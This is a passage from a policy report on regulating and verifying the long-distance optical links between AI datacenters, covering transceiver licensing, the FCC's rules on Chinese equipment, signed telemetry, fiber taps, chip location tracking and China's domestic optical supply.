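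The lock verifies the device but not its location. An owner could unlock a module in a telecom office and then carry it to an AI site. The owner also has physical control of the device and may be able to replace its software. A lock in the DSP would resist this better than one in the router, but chip designers would need to build it in, which would take at least one product generation. Pluggable modules would be harder to control because customers expect to use any brand in any router, and modules from countries outside the scheme would arrive unlocked.

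As with export thresholds, a developer could get around a limit on each device by installing more of them, so the limit would have to apply to all the devices at a site combined. Software locks would be a useful addition to licensing, mostly because they would give honest buyers a reason to finish the paperwork, but they would do little to stop an owner willing to tamper with the equipment.

### Few large buyers and many small ones

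Cloud companies accounted for 34 percent of optical transport revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Dell'Oro Group's *Optical transport equipment market up 15% year on year in 2Q 2026*. The largest of them buy directly from vendors, so a regulator could cover many of the biggest AI links by dealing with perhaps a dozen companies. These companies have known addresses and legal departments, and they depend on vendors for repairs and updates. The 34 percent figure is only a rough guide to AI links because it includes equipment for ordinary cloud traffic and leaves out equipment that telecom operators buy to build links for cloud customers.

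The other 66 percent comes mainly from telecom operators, along with other businesses and public bodies. At the 2025 market size of $16 billion, they would spend more than $10 billion a year on this equipment. Few of their links join two AI sites, but a rule covering every coherent transceiver would require licenses for all of those links.

About 200,000 ports of the 800ZR class are forecast for 2026. If an average application covered ten ports, there would be 20,000 applications, and at two hours each they would occupy about 22 full-time officials. The forecast is worldwide, so one country would receive fewer applications for this class, though older and embedded transceivers would add more. A government could afford that many officials, and automatic approval would leave them free to examine links between AI sites. Operators would bear much of the burden, because they would have to keep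 the register accurate through years of repairs and upgrades.

### The equipment already in use

A license on new sales would miss the large amount of equipment already sold. By March 2026, Acacia had shipped 750,000 ports of 400 Gb/s, which total 300 petabits per second, slightly more than the 276 that Epoch AI's hypothetical 23-site run would need. It had also shipped 100,000 ports of 1.2 Tb/s. Acacia's customers are spread around the world, and no developer could collect all these ports.

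The time until these ports wear out or become obsolete depends on how long owners keep them. Large cloud companies generally depreciate network equipment over five or six years, and telecom operators often keep it longer. If Acacia shipped the 750,000 ports evenly between the start of 2021 and March 2026, they would leave service roughly as follows:

| Assumed service life | Half the ports retired by | Last ports retired by |
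|---|---|---|
| 5 years | Mid-2028 | Early 2031 |
| 8 years | Mid-2031 | Early 2034 |
| 10 years | Mid-2033 | Early 2036 |

Sales have probably grown over that period, so the halfway dates are likely somewhat later. Vendors will also keep selling unregistered ports until a license requirement takes effect. If licensing began in 2028, some unregistered equipment would remain in use until about 2036, even with a service life of eight years.

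Forced replacement would be faster but very wasteful. Matching the capacity of Acacia's 400 Gb/s ports would take 375,000 ports of 800 Gb/s, nearly two years of shipments at the 2026 forecast. At the earlier assumed price of $10,000 each, they would cost $3.75 billion before installation. Such costs can also exceed the original budget, as they did in the US program to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from smaller operators' networks. 观察者网's *不少对美“光模块禁令”的解读，混淆了一些概念* (2026), an article about US equipment rules on a Chinese news site, puts the program's original funding at about $1.9 billion. In 2024 Congress authorized about $3 billion more.

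A regulator could leave old equipment in place and require owners to register any that is at AI sites. That would be a much smaller task than finding every port in the country, and inspectors could check the registrations by reading the equipment labels. Resale would still leave a gap, because when a cloud company upgrades from 400 Gb/s to 800 Gb/s, its old modules still work and a broker can sell them in small lots. Sellers could register old modules before resale, but a developer who needed only 80 could probably find a seller who hadn't.

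Advance notice of a license requirement makes the problem worse because buyers can stockpile equipment before it takes effect. In August 2026, on the day news broke of a possible US ban on Chinese transceivers, *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely* (Schuman, 2026) suggested that it might be time to stock up. A government could require vendors to keep sales records from the day it announces the requirement, so that it could trace stockpiles later.

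### How the FCC came to regulate transceivers

The ban under discussion is one of a series of FCC measures that come closer than any others to domestic control of optical transceivers. These measures are meant to keep equipment that officials consider a security risk out of American networks, not to limit AI.

The FCC's authority comes from its control of radio interference. Fast digital electronics emit radio energy as a side effect, so most need FCC authorization before anyone can import or sell them. Congress added a security test through the Covered List, a register of equipment and services that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. Listed equipment can't get a new authorization. The FCC adds entries only when a national security authority or Congress makes the required finding.

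The FCC's first list, in March 2021, named companies such as Huawei and ZTE. In December 2025 the FCC began listing whole categories of foreign-made products, starting with drones and later adding consumer routers, power inverters and advanced robots. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains that importers can keep selling already authorized models in these categories, but every new model or variant needs its own authorization. For companies listed by name, however, the FCC moved in June 2026 to bar imports of previously approved models too, according to FDD's *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026).

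On July 22 the FCC voted to extend the restrictions to parts inside other companies' products. The order prohibits authorization of a device with a "logic-bearing" component if the component's maker could not have gotten the whole device authorized itself. The definition covers parts that process data digitally. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the exceptions are components that are fixed, non-programmable and use no digital techniques. A coherent DSP almost certainly falls within the definition, so the order probably bars authorization of a new American or European transceiver that contains a Huawei DSP.

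The rule took effect on October 13, and nine days later the FCC enforced it against a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter that both contained chips from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon. The Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) notes that manufacturers have no complete list of companies whose components they must avoid. The FCC's list automatically includes subsidiaries, but HiSilicon wasn't on the list of subsidiaries that Huawei filed in 2023. A regulator licensing AI links would have the same difficulty with buyers, because a developer could apply through an affiliate that the regulator doesn't recognize.

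The July rule has little effect on most Chinese transceivers. It applies only to components from companies on the Covered List, and, as Quinn notes, the largest Chinese transceiver makers are not on it.

### The proposed ban on Chinese transceivers

On August 4, Reuters reported that the FCC was drafting a broader measure against new models of Chinese optical transceivers. Officials wanted to prevent Chinese companies from stealing data, installing malware or disrupting datacenters. They also hoped to act before the devices became as hard to remove as Huawei's telecom equipment. Three of Reuters' sources said the FCC would ban all imports of new models and then exempt many non-Chinese suppliers.

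The security argument is weaker than officials' concern suggests. Cignal AI sees no real security risk, since a transceiver can't store or analyze traffic and has no outside management connection. Cloud companies also often encrypt data before it reaches the transceiver. Quinn agrees that spying is implausible but considers sabotage possible, though there is no public example of a hidden implant in commercial computing hardware.

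Industry objected mainly to the loss of supply. Cignal AI estimates that Chinese companies earn about 60 percent of worldwide revenue from optical components used inside datacenters, and that Innolight alone earns 34 percent. American companies make many of the best lasers but lack the factories to assemble enough modules. In August the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, urged the FCC not to list transceivers. Its general counsel later said that a ban threatened to halt datacenter construction and leave chips that companies had already bought sitting idle.

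According to Quinn, no cloud company or optics maker had filed comments on transceivers with the FCC by September 21. But Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, CoreWeave and Cisco had met privately with White House officials. The Standard's *Trump's China data center curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying* reports that the companies said compliance could take up to a decade and warned that China might retaliate by withholding indium phosphide.

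Two equipment vendors estimated in Fierce Network's *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom* that a rushed start to American production would take two to three years, and that moving the whole supply chain would take five to ten. One said that customers expected to pay 5 to 7 percent more for American-made equipment, while manufacturers expected the difference to be about 25 percent. That vendor also feared that cloud companies would buy up the scarce supply and leave broadband and wireless operators short. Both vendors have an interest in avoiding the ban, but Cignal AI also expects replacement to take years.

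One possible compromise is to ban only Chinese transceivers that can carry 3.2 Tb/s. Two people familiar with the discussions said this threshold was under consideration. According to *EXCLUSIVE-Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data center tech* (2026), volume production of these transceivers should not begin until 2028, with widespread installation in 2029. American manufacturers would have time to expand, and cloud companies could keep buying the Chinese models they use now. In September, a bipartisan group introduced a separate bill that would bar Chinese-made transceivers only from sensitive federal systems.

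By mid-November the ban was moving forward despite the lobbying, according to The Standard, but the administration could still shelve it. The FCC had not published the text of the ban. TrendForce noted that it was still unclear what "new models" and "Chinese manufacturers" meant. Cignal AI illustrates the difficulty of defining a Chinese manufacturer with a module that Innolight sells under another brand and assembles in Malaysia, using a Marvell DSP and Lumentum optics.

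The ban would hardly affect links between distant sites. Cignal AI expects no major impact on coherent transceivers, because the leading suppliers make their modules outside China. The 3.2 Tb/s threshold would also be four times the 800 Gb/s rate of current coherent pluggables.

### What a license would have to add

The FCC can already keep a model of transceiver off the American market, which is an encouraging sign that governments could have the legal authority to license this equipment. But the FCC authorizes models, and once it approves one, a company can buy any number of units and install them anywhere without telling the agency. A license for AI links would need to record the owner, the serial numbers and both endpoints, none of which the FCC collects for transceivers.

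The agency has shown that it can review exemptions quickly. A foreign manufacturer in a listed category can apply for conditional approval, but it must disclose its ownership and supply chain and present a plan to move production to the United States. Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026) reports that the average review time has fallen from 40 days to 24, and that 71 companies have received approval. However, a license might cover thousands of purchases, far more than the number of companies approved.

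Repairs have caused more trouble because a previously authorized product in a listed category must stay identical to the approved version. The FCC has had to grant waivers for software updates and replacement parts, and in October it gave Intel a one-year waiver to change the hardware of robots already in use in its factories. In a news release, the FCC (2026) proposed permanent rules that would let installed equipment keep receiving updates. A license for optical links should include exceptions for repairs and updates from the start.

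### Delay, cost and the burden on telecom operators

The case for licensing is strongest for the largest links. Few buyers build them, and those buyers order so much equipment that vendors would notice if they tried to hide it. A regulator would also learn of a planned link before it carried any data. With the current order backlog, an application filed with the order could give more than a year's warning.

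The long wait for transceivers also leaves time for a licensing review. A 24-day review that begins when the buyer places its order would finish long before the transceivers arrived. Late approval could be expensive. If a 24-day delay idled the $150 billion of AI racks in Epoch AI's example, and the racks lost their value evenly over five years, it would cost about $2 billion. Delay would remain a problem for urgent orders and for changes to the route, so the law should set a deadline after which applications are approved automatically.

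Licensing would mostly avoid the costs that companies predicted in the FCC case. Those costs come from excluding the suppliers of more than half the market, whereas a license can leave every supplier in place. The main costs of licensing would be staff, record-keeping and, if the government required them, software locks. These could still discourage small module makers, which sell through distributors and often don't know the final user.

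Telecom operators have the best reason to object, since they would do much of the paperwork for a problem they didn't create. A government could exempt links with no AI site at either end and ask vendors for periodic sales totals instead. That would remove most of the burden, but it would let a developer buy transceivers through a company that claimed to be an ordinary operator. Inspectors might find those transceivers at a registered AI site, where the serial numbers would not match the license, but would be much less likely to find them at a site the developer had never registered.

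Operators might also worry about a government database of their routes, which would be valuable to saboteurs and competitors. The FCC already treats operators' outage reports as confidential, and a licensing agency could do the same with route records. It could also require detailed records only for links between AI sites. For exempt links, it could collect just the endpoints and capacity, or nothing at all.

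## Could the equipment report what it is doing?

A coherent receiver must measure the fiber's effects on the light to recover data. Its DSP estimates the light's dispersion, tracks its polarization and counts the errors it corrects. The equipment already produces many of the numbers a regulator would want, but only the owner receives them.

The Optical Internetworking Forum (OIF), the industry group that wrote the 400ZR specification, has standardized how pluggable modules report these numbers. OIF's *Implementation Agreement for Coherent CMIS* (2025) lists readings including transmitted and received power, noise, dispersion and how fast polarization changes. All are optional, but a module that supports them should update them every second.

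Dispersion is the most useful reading for a regulator because it increases with the length of the fiber. At 17 ps/nm per kilometer, a reading of 1,360 ps/nm suggests 80 km of standard fiber. The finest step in the OIF format is 1 ps/nm, which corresponds to about 60 meters of fiber. The type of fiber is a much larger source of error, because some long-distance cables have only about a quarter of the usual dispersion. A 1,000 km link using that fiber could be mistaken for 250 km of standard fiber.

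The error rate before correction is the share of received bits that the DSP had to repair. Operators watch it for early signs of damage. A regulator could learn little from it about a link's purpose, but a fluctuating error rate is some evidence that the module is receiving real light over a real fiber.

Vibration also affects the light, because moving a cable changes the light's polarization. *Intelligent Devices & Networking of Transport Networks*, Han's presentation from China Mobile's research institute, lists sensing through the coherent DSP as one way to monitor fiber. In a related field trial, modules that sampled optical power every 10 milliseconds helped software distinguish five kinds of fault, such as a broken fiber and a loose connector, with more than 95 percent accuracy. China Mobile also uses test instruments that send pulses down two fibers and compare the reflections to determine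 whether the fibers share a cable. That method was 96 percent accurate, and a regulator could use it to check a declared route. The standard OIF reading is much cruder and could show that something had shaken the cable, but not where.

### How a report would leave the building

A pluggable module has no outside management connection of its own, so it can communicate only with the switch or router it is plugged into. Quinn describes a small microcontroller inside each module that controls the DSP, sets the laser and handles this communication. According to OIF's *CMIS* (2025), an introduction to the Common Management Interface Specification, the router controls a two-wire connection through which it reads the module's memory, which holds the vendor's name, part and serial numbers, alarms and measurements. The module can also signal to the router that it needs attention.

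The router then gives the owner's staff and software access to the readings. An example screen in Nokia's *DWDM provisioning* shows dispersion, the error rate before correction and the signal quality in each polarization. OpenConfig, a set of data models that network operators maintain, gives such readings the same names on different brands of router, so an operator can collect them with one program. Many routers can stream the readings continuously.

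A report to a regulator would therefore pass from the DSP to the module's memory, then to the router, the owner's network manager and the internet. The owner controls that whole path and could change the reported numbers at any point along it. OIF is working on an Ethernet-based management connection for modules, but that would presumably still end at the owner's equipment.

The amount of data would be manageable. If each of the 200,000 800ZR-class ports forecast for 2026 sent one 500-byte record an hour, together they would produce less than a terabyte a year.

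### A record the owner can't rewrite

Sarbakysh and Moskvin's traffic monitor had the same weakness because it was software on the operator's own machines. A digital signature would largely solve this. During manufacture, each DSP would generate a secret key that never leaves the chip, and the vendor would register the matching public key. To request a record, the regulator would send a random number through the owner's network. The DSP would add its current readings and sign the result, and the regulator would check the signature with the public key. The owner could delay or discard the record but could not alter it without invalidating the signature.

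The DSP takes the measurements, so it has to sign them. If the microcontroller signed them instead, someone could feed it false readings from a substitute chip.

NVIDIA's network cards and switch chips already do something similar. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains that a computer can use this function to verify a device's hardware and software. For the ConnectX-8 card, the factory stores a certificate in write-protected memory. According to NVIDIA, each time the card starts, it generates further certificates and signs its "measurements" with the key for the last one. These measurements identify the device's firmware and configuration, not the state of the network. SNIA, a storage industry association, says the underlying standard, SPDM, is meant to verify a component's identity and the integrity of its firmware.

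No coherent module appears to sign its optical readings today. The main additions in OIF's *Common Management Interface Specification (CMIS)* (2024) were for other purposes, such as optics packaged next to a switch chip, and the list of changes OIF was considering in 2025 doesn't include signatures. The interface could probably carry them, since it supports longer messages as well as fixed memory locations. OIF has revised the coherent agreement four times since January 2020, so the format could change fairly quickly. New chips would take longer, and a government would have to require signing, because vendors can leave out optional functions.

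The following record is an illustration. It describes one of the 20 channels in the earlier 16 Tb/s link between sites 1,000 km apart.

| Field | Sample value | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Module identity | Serial number and public key | Which chip signed the record, unless someone has extracted its key |
| Far-end identity | Public key of the other module | Which module was at the other end of the fiber |
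| Regulator's random number | 128 random bits | The chip signed after the regulator sent the request |
| Time and record number | 14:00 UTC, record 48,211 | The order of the records, and whether any are missing |
| Firmware fingerprint | Matches an approved version | The chip was running known software |
| Line rate | 800 Gb/s | The most data the channel could carry |
| Dispersion | 17,000 ps/nm | The fiber is about 1,000 km long, if it is the standard type |
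| Round-trip delay | 10 milliseconds | The fiber is no more than about 1,000 km long |
| Received power and error rate | 0.1 milliwatts, 0.5 percent | The receiver was working with a plausible signal |
| Data sent in the past hour | 36 terabytes | The most useful data that left through this module |
| Site address | Owner's declaration | Nothing until someone inspects the site |

To report the far-end identity and the round-trip delay, the two modules would have to exchange signed messages over the fiber. Telecom framing standards already include a field in which each end sends a name, so that operators can detect a misconnected fiber. An operator types in that name and could enter a false one, but a signed reply would be much harder to forge.

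Lying about a link would be harder if the regulator compared records from both ends. If module A reports a connection to module B, the regulator should also have a record from B with the same line rate, a similar fiber length and a consistent time. Both fibers of a pair usually run in one cable, so a disturbance should appear at both ends. If an owner withheld one record, the regulator would easily see that the other had no match.

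An owner could still hide the destination with a relay. Suppose the link from site A ends at a telecom hut, where a router passes the data to a second link to site B. All four modules on the two links would produce accurate records, but none would show that A and B are connected. The regulator would also have to require records from the hut and work out which traffic continued to which site, which is hard if the router also carries other customers' traffic.

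The optical signal doesn't reveal the address. A module can measure the length of fiber to the other end, but not which building it is in. Inspectors would need to visit, compare serial numbers with the records and trace every fiber that leaves the site. They wouldn't have to check every module. If a site had 1,000 transceivers and 40 were missing from the records, a random check of 75 would find at least one of the 40 with about 95 percent probability. This works only if the inspectors can reach all the equipment, and it wouldn't find a cable that leaves from a room they don't know about.

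### Capacity, traffic and purpose

Optical readings are good evidence of capacity, because signed records would make it hard to misstate how many modules are active or what line rate they run at.

Traffic volume is hard to measure at the module because an Ethernet port transmits continuously, filling gaps between packets with idle symbols that the module sends along with the data. OIF's agreement includes counters for bits received from the fiber and from the router, but these appear to count the idle symbols too. If so, a module set to 800 Gb/s would record about 360 terabytes an hour whether the link was full or empty. The router's packet counters give the real volume, but the owner controls the router. A DSP designer could add a counter that ignores idle symbols, and the sample record assumes there is one.

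A signed count of this kind would set an upper limit on the real traffic, since an owner could add dummy packets but could not send more data than the counter recorded. In the 16 Tb/s example, two sites exchange gradients for one second in every ten-second step, so each channel is busy 10 percent of the time and carries 36 terabytes an hour. Low-communication training with one exchange every 100 steps would send only 0.36 terabytes an hour per channel. A very low count can therefore rule out synchronous training of a large model over that link. A high count is much weaker evidence that such training took place, because backups and ordinary cloud traffic can also produce one.

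The timing of traffic gives more information. A counter read every second would show a burst every ten seconds, a pattern that backups are unlikely to produce. But owners who knew that regulators looked for this pattern could fill the quiet periods with dummy data, which costs almost nothing on a private fiber.

Encryption usually hides the purpose of the traffic, because a DSP never handles readable data if the owner encrypts it first. Quinn notes that Microsoft encrypts all Azure traffic within and between regions by default.

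Han is more optimistic and proposes classifying encrypted traffic by packet size, packet spacing and connection duration. The examples include video, file downloads and questions to AI agents, but the presentation gives no accuracy figures for encrypted traffic. China Mobile's customers also have little reason to disguise their traffic, whereas a developer evading a compute cap would have a strong reason to disguise its gradients. Pattern analysis might help a regulator decide which links to inspect, but it would be weak evidence of a violation.

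### Line systems and fiber taps

A government could also collect reports from the line system, which can count the active channels whatever brand of transceiver sends them. Many line systems use a separate management channel between amplifier sites, which makes the link's route easier to establish. Line systems can't identify the modules at the two ends, and they can only estimate a channel's capacity from its width. Their reports also wouldn't cover short links that work without a line system.

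A fiber tap copies the traffic so someone other than the owner can examine it, without relying on the owner's equipment. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, an analysis by Cankaya last updated in April 2026, considers how two parties that distrust each other could use taps to verify what an AI datacenter does. The simplest tap is a piece of glass with no electronics that diverts 5 or 10 percent of the light to a second fiber. An active tap receives and retransmits the signal, which adds delay but lets it remove hidden messages from packet headers.

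In Cankaya's design, the verifier's device calculates a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the data changes, then adds the time and signs the result. The operator, not the device, stores the data. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes and asks for the data behind them. The operator supplies it to a secure cluster, which checks that it matches the hashes and may rerun the computation. Because the operator has to produce and explain the original data, this can reveal what the traffic was for, which optical readings can't.

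Encryption is less of a barrier here because the operator usually holds the keys and can hand them over after a session ends. The exception is hardware that keeps its keys secret even from the operator. NVIDIA is moving toward such hardware, but Cankaya estimates that most frontier AI computing still runs on unencrypted internal networks.

Cankaya favors taps at the datacenter's boundary because relatively little data crosses it when a site serves AI models to users. A group of 256 chips that generates 385,000 tokens (pieces of text) a second, at 250 bytes each with packaging, sends about 0.77 Gb/s. At that rate, a site with 200,000 chips would send about 600 Gb/s. Even if the real traffic were 100 times higher, the tapping hardware would cost about $885,000, or roughly 0.01 percent of the price of a datacenter that size.

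These estimates also help interpret capacity reports. A site with 16 Tb/s of outgoing links has about 27 times the capacity needed to serve text to users, by Cankaya's estimate. That would justify a question from the regulator but not an accusation, because copying data between cloud regions can also take a lot of bandwidth.

Tapping a link between distant sites is harder than Cankaya's figures suggest, because they assume cheap direct-detection receivers. A splitter on a long-distance fiber copies every channel, but only a coherent receiver with a compatible DSP can read any of them. When a separate transport system handles the long route, the tap can go on the short direct-detection link between that system and the router. Putting a coherent pluggable in the router removes that link, so the move to pluggables makes tapping harder. To cover the 16 Tb/s link in both directions, a verifier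 would need 40 coherent receivers, which would cost $400,000 at the price assumed earlier, and about 80 processors, which would cost another $400,000 at Cankaya's price of $5,000 each. The $800,000 total is still less than a third of the price of one rack of AI chips.

At the same prices, tapping each of Epoch AI's 6-petabit links in full would cost about $300 million. For similar volumes inside a datacenter, Cankaya proposes random sampling. Every fiber would have a splitter, and an optical switch would connect one fiber at a time to the processors, so the operator couldn't predict which data the tap would record. Inspecting 0.01 percent of the traffic between groups of chips this way would cost an estimated 0.2 percent of the price of the chips and their equipment.

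| | Transceivers | Line system | Independent tap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can show | Capacity, fiber length, the other end, perhaps volume | Active channels and their route | Volume and, with later checks, purpose |
| Must cooperate | DSP designers and the owner | Line system vendor and the owner | The owner, who must admit the verifier |
| Main blind spot | Modules that don't report | Short links without amplifiers | Fibers without a tap |
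| In use today | Unsigned readings | Unsigned channel monitoring | Taps for finance and security |
| Not yet demonstrated | Signed optical records | Signed records for a regulator | A complete system for verifying AI use |

Tap hardware has a better track record than the other options because regulators and exchanges already rely on it. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, has dozens of devices that record trading traffic with precise timestamps. Cankaya also cites a German network card approved for NATO secrets. None of these systems was designed to verify AI training, and Cankaya calls for a small working prototype. The most important unknown is how much secret communication would still get through. An early estimate is about 100 bits per second at the boundary, which is far too little to exchange gradients but enough to send instructions.

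### Tampering, secrets and backdoors

The owner of a transceiver has physical control of it for years, which allows time for an attack. A well-equipped laboratory might extract the secret key and use it to sign false records. If every chip has its own key, extracting one would compromise only one module, and the regulator might notice if records for the same serial number contradicted each other. An owner could also alter the light with a module that cancels dispersion, which would make a long fiber look short. The sample record includes the round-trip delay for this reason, because equipment can add delay but can't make light travel faster.

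Most evaders would find it easier to install modules that don't report. The modules already in use appear to have no reporting function. Vendors could perhaps add signing to some of them with a firmware update, but a key stored in software would be easier to steal. Signed records show what cooperating modules did, but can't rule out the presence of other modules. Taps similarly miss any fiber that bypasses them. With either method, the regulator needs physical inspection to confirm it has the full list of links.

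Owners would worry about what the records reveal. A competitor could use hourly traffic counts to learn when a company started a large training run and how often its sites synchronized. Polarization data could also reveal activity near a cable, such as construction or heavy vehicles. To limit this, the owner could keep the detailed records and send the regulator only a daily hash of them. The regulator could then demand a few records at random and use the hash to check whether the owner had changed them. A rule might also require only line rates and endpoints, since these are enough to measure capacity.

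The hardest objection is that other governments might not trust a chip with a reporting function required by the United States. Officials in Washington already fear sabotage through Chinese modules, and other governments could have the same fear about American DSPs. The function would also weaken the case that transceivers are useless for spying, because it would regularly send data from the module out of the building.

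The design could limit what such a function might leak. The module would send a record only when the router requested one, and the owner would read each record before forwarding it. Each record's signature would still look random, so a malicious chip could hide perhaps 32 bytes in it. At one record an hour, leaking the 2,000 gigabytes of a trillion-parameter model would take millions of years. But 32 bytes is enough for an encryption key, so the signing chip should not have access to any keys that protect customer data.

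A fear of remote shutdown is easier to address, because a module can report without accepting outside commands. Combining reporting with the software locks described earlier would make the fear reasonable, since a government could disable a link by refusing to renew a lock, so it would be wise to keep the two functions separate. Neither precaution rules out a hidden circuit that disables the module after some rare event, though that risk exists in today's modules too. Quinn cites researchers who built such a circuit into a working chip and said that even "the most diligent tester" would never encounter it.

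Taps avoid much of this problem because each side can use its own hardware. In Cankaya's design, the operator puts a splitter on the cable that carries the verifier's hashes out of the building. The operator can then recalculate the hashes from its own copy of the data and confirm that the cable carried nothing else. Taps are therefore the better choice for rival governments. Signed reporting in transceivers better suits a government that regulates its own companies, or allies that already trust one another's chips.

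### How this compares with tracking AI chips

Congress is considering location checks for AI chips, the closest legislative parallel to reporting by optical equipment. The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop companies from smuggling advanced chips to China. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that are exported or moved within a foreign country (as quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

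The mechanism can be hardware, software or a physical measure. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the options include inspections, company statements and location signals from the chip. With location signals, a server at a known place typically sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. As with the round-trip delay in the sample record, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 km away. Network delays can make the chip look farther away than it is, but not closer.

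People disagree about whether this would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. Makers of coherent DSPs might respond similarly to a reporting rule, so a government would do well to get independent technical advice before accepting their word on whether they could comply.

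Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, so owners would have time to move chips before a visit. The objection is stronger for transceivers, which are easier to carry away.

As of December 3, 2026, the act was not yet law, but the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defense bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), and the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed the chip measures on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The head of an AI safety advocacy group gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing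 (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). NVIDIA has announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

Location tracking suits AI chips better than transceivers. An AI chip sits in a server with a network connection and plenty of computing power, and the law mainly depends on which country the chip is in. Enforcing a rule on links would require knowing which two buildings a transceiver connects. Timing signals over the internet can't reliably distinguish sites 15 miles apart, because the round-trip time differs by only about a quarter of a millisecond. Like export controls, the act wouldn't cover chips that never leave the United States.

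Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers will get around any single point of control and recommends several layers of rules. Chip tracking and optical reporting could be two of those layers. Optical records can show how much capacity joins two addresses but not whether there are AI chips at either one. If the chips reported their locations, or inspectors counted them, the regulator would know which addresses had AI chips and could ignore the records from most other links.

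## How much of this equipment can China make for itself?

A developer that American, Japanese and European suppliers refuse to serve could turn to Huawei, ZTE or FiberHome, all of which sell complete optical transport systems. Chinese telecom operators already run a national network of 400 Gb/s coherent links on equipment from these companies. It is harder to establish how much foreign technology the equipment contains. Chinese companies have made progress on the parts that ZTE could not replace in 2018, but much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. The coherent DSP is the part most likely to still depend on foreign technology, because the newest DSPs need a manufacturing process that China can't yet run well.

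### A national network at 400 Gb/s

In March 2024, China Mobile opened the first link of a new backbone, between Beijing and Inner Mongolia. ZTE said in a press release that the finished network would connect all eight hubs of "east data, west computing", a state program that places datacenters in western provinces to serve the crowded east. China Mobile bought all the equipment from three Chinese vendors, Huawei, ZTE and FiberHome.

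Huawei's product brochure *全系列400G/800G解决方案* describes what is apparently the same network, without naming the operator. The network reaches 31 provincial regions and has more than 190,000 km of links. Each line carries 80 channels of 400 Gb/s, or 32 Tb/s in total, four times the capacity of the previous generation. Half the channels on one line could therefore carry the 16 Tb/s in the earlier training example.

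These are company figures, but the research firm LightCounting provides some independent support. In its report *The 25th CIOE Information and Communication Post-Show Report*, Kozlov and Cao (2024) expected China's three main operators to have more than 9,000 ports of 400 Gb/s in their networks by June 2024. That is enough for about 110 links of 16 Tb/s. Acacia has shipped far more 400 Gb/s ports, but the Chinese ones use a format that works over distances of up to 2,000 km.

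The format is QPSK, in which each symbol is one of four states of the light per polarization. It carries half as many bits per symbol as 16QAM, which lets the signal travel farther, but the transceivers must send about 130 billion symbols a second to carry 400 Gb/s. Each channel needs 150 gigahertz of spectrum, so 80 channels fill 12 terahertz, more than twice the band of a standard amplifier.

A line system that wide is difficult to build. In the ZTE white paper *单波 400G 长距光传输技术白皮书*, 冯 and 陈 (2023) explain that shorter wavelengths lose power to longer ones as they travel together. They simulated five spans of fiber with the amplifiers at their default settings. At the far end, power across the shorter-wavelength half of the spectrum varied by 18.5 decibels, a factor of about 70. Software that adjusted the amplifiers and filters reduced the variation to 1.5 decibels.

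The balance also shifts whenever an operator adds or removes channels. In another simulation, losing 15 channels at the short-wavelength end worsened the signal-to-noise ratio at the long-wavelength end by 5.2 decibels, enough to interrupt service. ZTE therefore fills every unused channel with dummy light and replaces it with a real signal when a customer needs the capacity. An operator's decision to rely on such a system nationwide is better evidence of Chinese skill in line systems than manufacturers' product specifications.

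ZTE and China Mobile had tested the transceivers a year earlier on a live cable between Ningbo, on the east coast, and Guiyang, in the southwest. The signal crossed 45 spans and 2,800 km without errors and with more than 3 decibels of margin. The team then added low-noise amplifiers that boost the light within the fiber, and reached 5,616 km without converting the signal to electrical form along the way. That is twice the length of the route, so the light probably went to the far end and back. Only the participants have reported the result, but the distance is well beyond what a link between two AI sites in the same country would normally need.

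Faster equipment is at an earlier stage. *Ultra-High-Speed Optical Transceivers and Core Components*, a ZTE article (Shen, 2026), says that operators are deploying 400 Gb/s channels on long routes and 800 Gb/s channels within metropolitan areas, while long-distance 800 Gb/s is still in development. ZTE has reported an 800 Gb/s trial over 2,000 km, but it needed a newer type of fiber and extra amplification. A developer building a 16 Tb/s link could use 400 Gb/s transceivers instead, so this gap would matter little to them.

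### The parts ZTE could not replace in 2018

The 2018 denial order cut ZTE off from American optical parts that it could not replace. Its position now looks much stronger:

| Part | ZTE's source in 2018 | Chinese supply now | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunable laser | United States only | ZTE reports its own | Company claim; no sign of volume use |
| Wavelength-selective switch | United States only | Chinese systems use wide-band versions | Switches in use, but origin unclear |
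| Modulator and receiver | Mostly inside Acacia's transceivers | ZTE reports its own design; other Chinese makers exist | Company claims, with some outside support |
| Coherent DSP | Acacia | Huawei designs its own; ZTE claims to | Independent for Huawei, company claim for ZTE |

The laser is the clearest reported advance. Shen reports a linewidth of 30 kilohertz, which means the laser's frequency jitters very little and is steady enough for long-distance systems. The laser can also tune across 12 terahertz in 240 steps, so one part can serve any channel on the new backbone. Shen says mainstream lasers cover half that range.

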